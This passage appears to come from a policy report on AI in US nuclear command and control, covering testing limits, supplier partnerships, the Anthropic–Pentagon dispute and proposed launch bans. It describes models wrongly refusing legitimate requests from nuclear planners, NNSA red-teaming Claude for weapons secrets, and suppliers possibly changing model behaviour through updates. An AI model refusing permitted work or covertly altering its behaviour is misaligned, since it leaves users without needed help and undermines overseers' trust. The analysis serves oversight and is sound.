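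| Operational testing | The armed services, with oversight from DOT&E | How well a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions | Events too rare to reproduce |

Nuclear surety is the strictest of these. Hays describes it as leaving "no margin for error". Its standards require positive measures to prevent accidents involving weapons from causing a nuclear explosion, to prevent unauthorized arming or launch, and to keep weapons secure. These standards belong to the "never" half of the always/never rule, which does not protect against a bad warning. Surety reviewers could therefore approve a warning classifier after confirming that it cannot send a launch order, without checking how often it mistakes sunlight for a missile.

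Congress ordered the Failsafe Review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. It has the widest scope because it includes the warning system, but a single review can cover only the software that exists at the time. Yearly cyber assessments are frequent enough to catch newer software, but they focus on attacks. According to GAO, the new warning satellite programme ran four cybersecurity tests in 2025, reported no significant findings and received its authority to operate that October. Those tests would not show whether a detector mistakes glare for a rocket plume.

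Operational testing comes closest to checking whether a system gives useful and correct results. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives reason for concern about weapons in general. The office could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found only four (36%) fully effective, down from 53% over the previous nine years. The drop may be chance, since a result this low would turn up about one year in five if the true rate were still 53%.

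Inadequate testing is a greater worry for learned software. DOT&E considered the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems. Common problems included unvalidated simulations and networks that cyber testers were not allowed to test. Some systems had reached users before any operational test. This is likely to become more common if the Pentagon buys AI faster.

The office is also losing staff. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support, to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth said this would remove duplication and speed up the delivery of weapons. The services would still run their own tests, but they also buy the systems, and an independent office is most useful when a service wants to field something that isn't ready. Congress has since partly protected certain test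 teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Secretary must give Congress a specified certification before eliminating them.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines how STRATCOM estimates the reliability of its weapons and command procedures. Hayes argues that these methods may give commanders false confidence that they could control nuclear operations while under nuclear attack.

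### How many tests would be enough

Even a well-funded testing office could not prove by testing alone that a failure is extremely rare. Suppose software fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

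Testers need about 300 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a hundred, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. If one of those three million tests fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

An error rate of one in a million is an example, not an official requirement, but it isn't absurdly strict. With 20 launches a shift and three shifts a day at Buckley, software with that error rate would misjudge a launch about once every 46 years. At that pace, three million real launches would take 137 years.

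Simulation is much faster. If each simulated launch takes a minute, a thousand computers could run three million in about two days. But the formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand slightly altered copies of one recorded launch provide little more evidence than the original. If the simulator leaves out a kind of event that makes up 1% of real cases, and the software gets half of those wrong, the true failure rate is at least 0.5%, or 5,000 times the one in a million that three million successful tests seemed to show.

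Updates are also a problem, because test results apply only to the version that passed. If engineers changed the detector every month, crews would see about 1,800 real launches between updates. A month without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below one in 600 launches. Engineers should rerun all the old recordings on each new version, but after many rounds they may end up fitting the software to those recordings.

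Using separate sensors can avoid some of the testing needed to show that a system rarely fails. If two detectors each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail in about one case in a million. Testers need only about 3,000 trials to check each detector. Confirming independence to the same standard would take millions more trials, so testers would have to rely on evidence of how engineers had kept the two detectors separate.

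### Guidance and a proposed risk framework

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists reported that there was "no existing government guidance" to manage or limit the use of AI in NC3. This was an overstatement even then, because the Biden framework and the 2025 defence act both addressed human control. The Federation was more convincing when it said that officials had no agreed way to assess a particular proposal or compare it with a solution that did not use AI. For example, a rule that a human must decide does not help an official choose between a machine-learning filter for glare and a second satellite.

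The broad version of the finding no longer holds, because Congress ordered a department-wide security policy and an assessment framework, and the June 2026 memorandum called for standard testing methods. But these are general rules for military or national security AI, and they do not publicly set an acceptable false-alarm rate for nuclear warning, require independent training data for each sensor or specify when a new model needs a fresh nuclear review. Classified rules may do some of this, so the gap is certain only in public guidance.

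The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that STRATCOM, the Pentagon's nuclear and policy offices, its research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration write a common risk framework. STRATCOM and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. It also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, or to one of its subcommittees, because the council has no members who specialise in AI.

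The framework would test how often a model produces fabricated information, using data similar to what it would process in service. It would measure how operators use the software when tired, distracted or under pressure. Specialists would also attack the system to see how the model and its operators respond. Systems whose failure could lead to escalation would face stricter oversight than, for example, a model used to study how warheads age.

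Testing operators and software together is the best part of the proposal, because the experiments on automation bias suggest that a model's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of the decisions people will make with it. But the list of tests fits language models better than warning sensors. A launch detector doesn't fabricate text, and its most dangerous fault may be an error it shares with another detector. The framework would need a test for shared errors and a comparison with simpler fixes, like the one the organisation's 2025 report recommended.

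The proposal would also give STRATCOM too much control. The command would help write the rules, set the requirements and help judge whether the software was safe enough. Its knowledge of nuclear operations is essential, but an office that doesn't need the software should be able to reject it. DOT&E would be an obvious choice if it had enough staff, yet the memo gives it no role.

The framework's largest omission is conventional systems. It would cover only NC3 and warhead maintenance, so Maven's truck count could still reach a nuclear briefing without review. Requiring staff to label information that came from software would help close this gap.

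GAO reports that the programme for the polar warning satellites does not plan to adopt a newer Pentagon security standard, partly because it had fixed its requirements before the standard existed. The programme's managers say that their other protections do a similar job. A framework for AI could also go unadopted if it arrives after the main NC3 programmes have settled their designs, unless it also applies to every later update.

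## Classified work between AI companies and nuclear agencies

The Pentagon gets its most capable language models from private companies. Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that builds and maintains US nuclear warheads. These arrangements have different purposes, though they are easy to confuse because they all involve AI, secrecy and national security.

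| Purpose | Parties and dates | Models | Stated use | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for weapons knowledge | Anthropic and NNSA, since April 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Finding out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon | Top secret |
| Laboratory research | OpenAI and three weapons laboratories, since January 2025 | o-series reasoning models | Science, including how plutonium ages | Classified network, level not announced |
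| Military networks | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon, since late 2024 | Claude | Intelligence analysis and planning | Up to top secret |
| Military networks | The Pentagon with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, July 2025 | Not named | AI agents for various missions | Not announced |
| Military networks | The Pentagon with eight companies, May 2026 | Not named | Combining data and supporting decisions | Secret and top secret |

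### Testing whether a model reveals weapons secrets

Anthropic, which develops Claude, cannot easily judge whether an answer about nuclear physics would help a bomb-maker, because much of the knowledge it would need is secret. NNSA's experts have that knowledge, and since April 2024 they have been red-teaming Claude, deliberately trying to get dangerous answers out of it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top-secret environment.

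After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share with uncleared staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that in a trial on hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones and was 96.2% accurate overall.

Those three figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas in ordinary use almost none are. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 4%. In real use the classifier did raise false alarms, for example on conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, identified those conversations as harmless.

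This work is meant to keep weapons knowledge from the public. Anthropic's account doesn't mention NNSA using Claude to warn of an attack or plan a strike.

### Research at the weapons laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply its reasoning models to government scientists. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company and Microsoft would install o1 or a similar model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for US nuclear warheads, would share it.

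Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. It also listed nuclear security, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. The company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for that work, with advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances.

NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running the o-series models, and it listed the study of plutonium ageing among their future uses. Warheads contain plutonium parts that are decades old, and the United States no longer conducts nuclear test explosions, so scientists rely on experiments and calculations to judge whether the weapons would still work. A mistake in that research could affect the "always" half of the always/never rule, but scientists have months or years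 to find it, rather than the minutes available for a launch decision.

### Models on military networks

In late 2024, Anthropic also became the first major AI company to get its models onto classified military networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this through Amazon, which hosts secret government data, and Palantir, a software company with long-standing military contracts.

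The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. Each company could earn up to $200 million for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The announcement did not mention nuclear forces (CDAO, 2025).

According to the same announcement, the office was already giving the combatant commands general-purpose language models through an Army service, and had embedded models in the Maven Smart System. This matters more for NC3 than the contracts do. STRATCOM is a combatant command, so its staff probably had a language model available by mid-2025. If an officer used one to shorten an intelligence report, that would be an example of the "indirect integration" that General Cotton had warned about.

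On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies' products will "augment warfighter decision-making" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains that Level 6 is the standard for classified data in the cloud and Level 7 covers top-secret and other highly sensitive information.

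The announcement does not show that eight new models were running on those networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were still finalising details, and several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for the contracts' full wording, whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, and how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of rival models. The answers would show whether any supplier had kept its own limits.

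### Whether the partnerships point to NC3

In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues concluded that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 was "highly likely" to be under way already. They relied on Cotton's statement to the Senate that AI would be central to modernising NC3, OpenAI's agreement with the laboratories and Anthropic's work with NNSA. (They name the model in the 2024 tests as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Axios reported at the time that it was Claude 3 Sonnet.)

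The two partnerships are weak evidence that language models are being integrated into NC3, because both would make sense even if nobody planned to do that. NNSA would still want to keep bomb-making knowledge out of public chatbots, and its scientists would still want better research tools. Suppose the partnerships had a 95% chance of existing if integration was under way and a 90% chance if it wasn't. Under the same rule used to weigh sensor alarms, someone who had thought integration 50% likely would then raise that probability only to 51%. NNSA also doesn't run the warning sensors, advise the President during an attack or send orders to the forces.

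Cotton's statement is much better evidence because he commanded the organisation that would use the software, but it described a plan. The military network agreements are more relevant than the laboratory work because they give models to people who write intelligence reports and plan operations.

Saltini and colleagues are probably right if integration includes studies, prototypes and office tools at STRATCOM, but no public evidence supports the narrower claim that a language model in service helps assess missile attacks or draft nuclear options.

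A statement from STRATCOM, NORAD or the Space Force that named both the model and the NC3 system using it would settle the matter, as would a contract for an NC3 programme that specified a trained model, or a report by government testers who had examined one. Approval for a top-secret network would not be enough, because those networks also carry much work unrelated to nuclear weapons.

### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

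AI companies usually sell their models with a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with them. Hegseth set out to remove such limits in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't behave as its users intend.

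Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop both limits. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to comply.

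Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might one day prove necessary. He said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

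The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but objected to a private company having a say. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Another official gave Semafor a practical reason: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Officials also argued that the law already binds the military, whatever a supplier's policy. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal language that would let the Pentagon ignore the two limits at will.

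If neither side wanted Claude used in these ways, their disagreement was over who would decide the doubtful cases. The Pentagon could point out that voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and Anthropic that it knew better than its customers where its model was likely to fail.

Neither limit would have prevented the use of Claude in a nuclear briefing. Summarising a missile attack for the President is not surveillance of Americans, and a model that does this is not an autonomous weapon as long as a human orders the response. Even if Anthropic had won the argument, its contract would have allowed most of the uses of language models that matter for NC3.

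### The missile hypothetical

A question about a missile attack played a part in the quarrel, although accounts of it conflict. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

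According to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the exchange took place in January and the weapon discussed was an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official summed up Amodei's answer as saying that the government could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

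No transcript is public, so it isn't possible to say who is right. Pentagon officials cited the story as a flashpoint. They also cited the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, in which the military had reportedly used Claude.

The hypothetical was about shooting a missile down, not launching one. Neither article reports that Claude was part of a missile-defence or warning system. A language model would be an odd choice for intercepting a missile anyway, because tracking software does that job with equations of motion. The worry behind the question was still reasonable, because officers would barely have time during an attack to telephone the President's advisers, let alone a supplier.

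### The supply-chain label and the courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Governments normally reserve such labels for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

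The Pentagon used two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation made under a defence procurement law on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic again in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The court found this designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

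The other designation rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and Anthropic challenged it at the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, although it thought the company was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May that a government unhappy with a model could just decline to buy it. The Pentagon's lawyers later argued that Anthropic's win in California was irrelevant because the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

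On 25 September the appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of late November the ruling still stood.

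### What a supplier controls after delivery

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it, change it quickly or cut a customer off. The company loses most of that control when it delivers a copy to a classified network. The model then runs on computers that the government or a cleared cloud company operates, with no connection to the public internet.

The usage terms still apply, but a supplier that can't see the network can't detect a breach unless someone reports it. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir after the Maduro raid how the military had used Claude, and a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies having expressed concern.

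Refusals are harder to remove. A developer trains a model to turn down certain requests, and the model keeps doing so even without a connection to the supplier. An "any lawful use" clause in the contract does not change this behaviour, so a model trained to avoid questions about nuclear weapons might refuse a legitimate request from a nuclear planner. If it wrongly refused one such request in 200, a team that made 20 requests during a crisis would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. A supplier can reduce this risk by training a special version, and Anthropic says it has built custom models for national security customers.

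The supplier also decides what goes into each new version, while the customer decides whether to install it. The Pentagon is concerned that a supplier could use an update to change a model's behaviour in ways testers would miss. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This reasoning could apply to any company that updates a model, not only one that disagrees with the government. President Trump's June memorandum applies its rule against unapproved changes to every supplier.

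A supplier keeps some influence after delivery if its staff have access to the model. Its engineers know best how to install the model, find faults and adjust it, but they need security clearances to work on a classified system. Cleared engineers may learn how the customer uses the model, as OpenAI's researchers would when advising on use cases at the laboratories. If the company withdrew its engineers, the model would keep running, but the customer would have to deal with new faults alone.

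The government could keep its own copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and retrain it to refuse fewer requests. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had deliberately included such models among its new sources. The Pentagon would need its own experts to maintain them, and a clumsy attempt to remove refusals could damage a model in other ways.

### Depending on a supplier in a system that must always work

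Michael has described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what would happen if they lost access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). In May he said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The risk of losing access is a good reason to have several suppliers, whatever one thinks of the label.

Either the customer or the company can interrupt the supply of a model. Amodei had offered to keep Claude available during a handover, but the Pentagon ordered its removal. An ordinary planning office can probably cope with a six-month changeover, but NC3 has to keep working without interruption throughout.

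A second supplier helps most if its failures are independent of the first's. Suppose two models are each available 99.9% of the time. Each would be out of service for nearly nine hours a year, but if their failures were independent, both would be out together for only about 32 seconds. If both ran in the same cloud, an hour-long cloud failure each year would make both unavailable for that hour. Several of the companies on the Pentagon's list sell models and others sell the computers they run on, so counting the suppliers overstates the protection they provide.

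Models are also poor substitutes for one another. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, one model recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use nearly three times as often as another. A STRATCOM team that switched suppliers during a crisis might get different advice from the same reports. The team would need to test each replacement in advance, using the team's own instructions and displays.

Hegseth's strategy makes that harder. He told officials to arrange for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. Frequent updates suit office work, where a bad answer does little harm and newer models are usually better. A nuclear planning tool would need a version that stayed the same long enough for thorough testing, and a supplier willing to support that version for years. The strategy's public text makes no exception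 for nuclear systems, although its classified annex might.

The other precaution is to keep people able to do the work themselves. If software drafts strike options every day, planners will get less practice at drafting them, and commanders may decide they need fewer planners. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's proposal that the Pentagon study how AI affects essential military skills. STRATCOM could learn more by switching the software off without notice during exercises and timing how long its staff take to draft options by hand. Staff could go back to doing this in a slow crisis, but they would have no time for it with missiles already in the air, so the President's briefing should never depend on a model that might be unavailable.

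## Who can order a launch, and what the law says about machines

Only the President can order a launch, however much software goes into the briefing. This power comes with the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing on launch authority, the President does not need the agreement of Congress or the military, and neither can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but they can only argue against a lawful order they think is unwise. General John Hyten, who then led STRATCOM, said in 2017 that he would tell a President if an order was illegal and expected them to then work out a lawful alternative together.

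Presidents have also delegated this power. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised several senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. If no law forbade it, a President might claim that the power to delegate the decision to a general extends to delegating it to a machine.

### How an order reaches the missiles

Blair and other former launch officers have publicly described the procedure. A military aide stays near the President with a briefcase that contains the prepared attack options. After the President chooses one, an officer in the Pentagon's war room reads out a short challenge code, and the President answers with the matching code from a card. The officer can tell from the answer that the speaker holds the card, but not whether the speaker understands the situation.

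Staff in the war room then write the order as an emergency action message, a short coded text that gives the chosen option, the launch time and the codes crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. They send it over several routes at once, so that at least one should survive an attack. The routes include hardened satellites and the E-6B aircraft, which relays orders to submarines and, according to the Congressional Research Service, can also serve as an airborne launch centre.

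In each underground launch centre, two officers decode the message and compare its codes with sealed ones from a locked safe. If the codes match, both officers turn their launch switches at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Five centres share control of each squadron of missiles, and the missiles launch immediately when two of the five send the command. One crew that refuses can't stop the launch, and a rogue crew can't easily start one, because the other crews can block it. On a submarine, several officers check the message, which also contains the combination to a safe holding a key the captain needs.

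| Step | What people must do | What machines already do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The President chooses an option | Store the prepared options and calculate their effects |
| Authentication | The President reads a code and an officer checks it | Carry the call |
| Writing the order | Officers confirm that the message matches the President's choice | Format and encode the message |
| Sending the order | Officers release the message | Relay and repeat it across the network |
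| Validation by crews | Two or more people compare the codes | Receive the message |
| Launch | Two or more people act together | Run the launch sequence and guide the missile |

All the two-person checks come after the President has decided. They protect against an impostor, a forged message or a rogue crew, but not against a false warning.

Machine learning has little to offer in most of these steps. Ordinary software can compare two codes perfectly, so a trained model that was right 99.99% of the time would be worse. People still make the comparison so that a fault or an intruder in one computer cannot launch a missile. Machine learning is most likely to be useful in sending the order, because a model could help choose the route, as General Neuman suggested. This would not change the content of the order.

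### What the rules cover, word by word

Small differences in wording determine which of the earlier steps American rules on AI and nuclear weapons cover. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers warnings and advice, as it does in the 2024 framework that President Trump rescinded. But the review does not define which actions are critical, or what a person has to do to be in the loop. An officer who looks at a score and clicks "accept" might count. The review is also a statement of policy, which a later President can replace.

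Congress used narrower wording in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. It declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and the Congressional Research Service quotes the three safeguards it meant: the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and positive human action in carrying out the President's decision. The list does not include "informing". The word "should" also makes the section a goal instead of a ban, so an official could argue that a model that helped check launch messages would strengthen a safeguard.

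The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that, as Liang points out, has never been clearly defined. The directive has little bearing on warning or advice, because software such as a filter for infrared data is not a weapon. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in a June 2026 memorandum, so its future content is uncertain.

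Three Senate texts from 2026 would go further and prohibit certain uses outright. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". It would also tie most other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, so later changes to the directive could not loosen those rules.

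The Guardrails Act treats nuclear weapons more strictly than other weapons. The Secretary of Defense could waive its limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time by certifying that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the weapon makes no more errors than trained people doing the same job. The bill allows no such waiver for nuclear launch. *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Slotkin's office, states the principle that some decisions should stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", so a more accurate model would not be a reason to lift the ban.

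The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, has the same ban on execution and adds a ban on using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". The addition matters because target selection comes before the President's decision. The bill would also make it Pentagon policy that AI may support analysis and recommendations but may not replace accountable human judgement in decisions about the use of force.

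Gillibrand's bill also sets out an approval process for "high-consequence" uses of AI, which may matter more for NC3 than the ban. An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had:

- tested the software in realistic conditions;
- documented its known failures;
- prepared a fallback in case it broke down;
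- arranged to keep records of what it did.

Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first use, but in extraordinary circumstances the Pentagon could notify it up to 48 hours afterwards. Suppliers of the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report poisoned training data and seven days to report certain kinds of dangerous model behaviour.

This would add the focus on accuracy that the existing checks lack, but the drafting is muddled. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions anything related to NC3, while the list of uses that the Pentagon must put in this category includes only nuclear target selection and launch. The bill therefore requires an approval process for two uses that it bans elsewhere. Warning software is not on the list, so the bill may leave the Secretary of Defense to decide whether such software needs approval.

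Both senators also take their definition of AI from a 2020 law. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to serve goals that people have set, whether or not the system learned from data. Read literally, a ban on using such systems to execute a launch could prohibit the program that formats the launch message, or even the computer that runs the missile's launch sequence. The senators surely don't intend this, and a list of exempt functions would solve the problem.

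The third text is part of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the committee finished on 10 June. It would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang reports that most of the committee's language on AI came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023.

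Slotkin's bill covers the *execution* of a launch, so a machine could arguably choose to launch if human crews carried out the order. Her office plainly wants to prevent that, since its summary of the bill says the decision must belong to the commander in chief alone. The committee's text covers the *decision*, so software could arguably carry out a launch that the President had chosen. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's version as essentially a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, which obscures the difference between deciding on a launch and carrying it out. A law that covered both the decision and its execution would close both gaps.

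The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill is otherwise friendly to military AI. Alongside the prohibited uses, the committee lists a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed". One section is titled "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". If it would require software to show the sources for its outputs, it could improve a nuclear briefing more than the launch ban would. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected against an adaptive enemy, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

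The House Armed Services Committee's much looser version required the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to officials.

Negotiators then combined the two versions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. Its research title keeps a Senate section on alternative ways to test new weapons and includes a pilot programme for protecting the data in AI systems. Neither the research title nor the procurement title contains the launch ban. This is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the ban, because the Senate committee had put its AI rules much later in its bill, next to those on cybersecurity. The launch ban should count as a proposal until it appears in a version that Congress has passed.

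### Five uses under six texts

The differences are easier to see in specific cases. Suppose the President still gives the order, but a trained model does one of these jobs:

- **Filtering:** it removes glare from infrared data before officers see them.
- **Declaring an attack credible:** it reports to the President that an attack is real, with no officer's approval.
- **Ranking options:** it puts strike options in order, and the STRATCOM commander reads the list to the President.
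- **Drafting:** it writes the emergency action message, and an officer checks it.
- **Sending:** it transmits the finished message without waiting for an officer to release it.

In the table, "allowed" means only that the text does not prohibit the use, though another rule might. The entries are interpretations of the published text, and Pentagon lawyers might reach different conclusions.

| Text | Filtering | Declaring an attack credible | Ranking options | Drafting | Sending |
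|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Unclear | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Section 1638 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| AI Guardrails Act | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Barred |
| Gillibrand's bill | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Barred |
| Senate committee's 2027 bill | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear |

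The column on declaring an attack credible is the most worrying. Only the 2022 review, a policy statement from the previous administration, clearly rules out leaving this judgement to a machine. The two Senate texts marked "unclear" might cover it. A judgement that missiles are on their way could count as a "decision involving the use of force" under Gillibrand's policy, or as part of the "decision to initiate" a launch under the committee's. But a Pentagon lawyer could just as easily classify the judgement as a report rather than a decision.

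It is unclear whether filtering would meet the 2022 review's standard of keeping a human in the loop. Officers would examine every detection the filter let through, so in one sense a person would be in the loop. But if the filter discarded a detection of a real missile's heat, no person would have taken part in that decision.

Every strike option is partly a list of targets, so a model that drew up the list would break Gillibrand's ban on target selection. The ban might not cover a model that only ranked lists written by officers, although the ranking would still influence which targets the President chose. The ban would probably rule out some of the adaptive planning that General Cotton wanted. The Senate committee left the ban out of its bill, which may matter more to STRATCOM than anything the committee included.

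Section 1638 requires "positive human actions" during execution. Whether this limits a machine's role in drafting or sending the launch message depends on where execution begins. Officers call the message an execution order, so sending it is hard to separate from executing a launch. Drafting it is less clearly part of execution. Even if a machine did both, the crews would still turn their switches, and that might be enough to meet the requirement.

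### Whether assistance can become authority

Supporters of a launch ban want a boundary that anyone can recognise. The President either gave the order or didn't, and inspectors can check whether a computer has any connection that would let it send one. Nobody can similarly measure how much a display influenced a President. A rule against influence would also be too broad, because Presidents have relied on machines to detect attacks for as long as missiles have existed, and a radar that detects a real attack should influence the decision. Keeping formal authority with one person also makes it clear who is responsible.

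Critics reply that a person can hold the authority while the software determines how they use it. Daryl Kimball made this case to an assembly of Nobel laureates in July 2026, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He argued that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. Those plans exist long before any crisis, so a President could choose freely among options that no person had examined closely.

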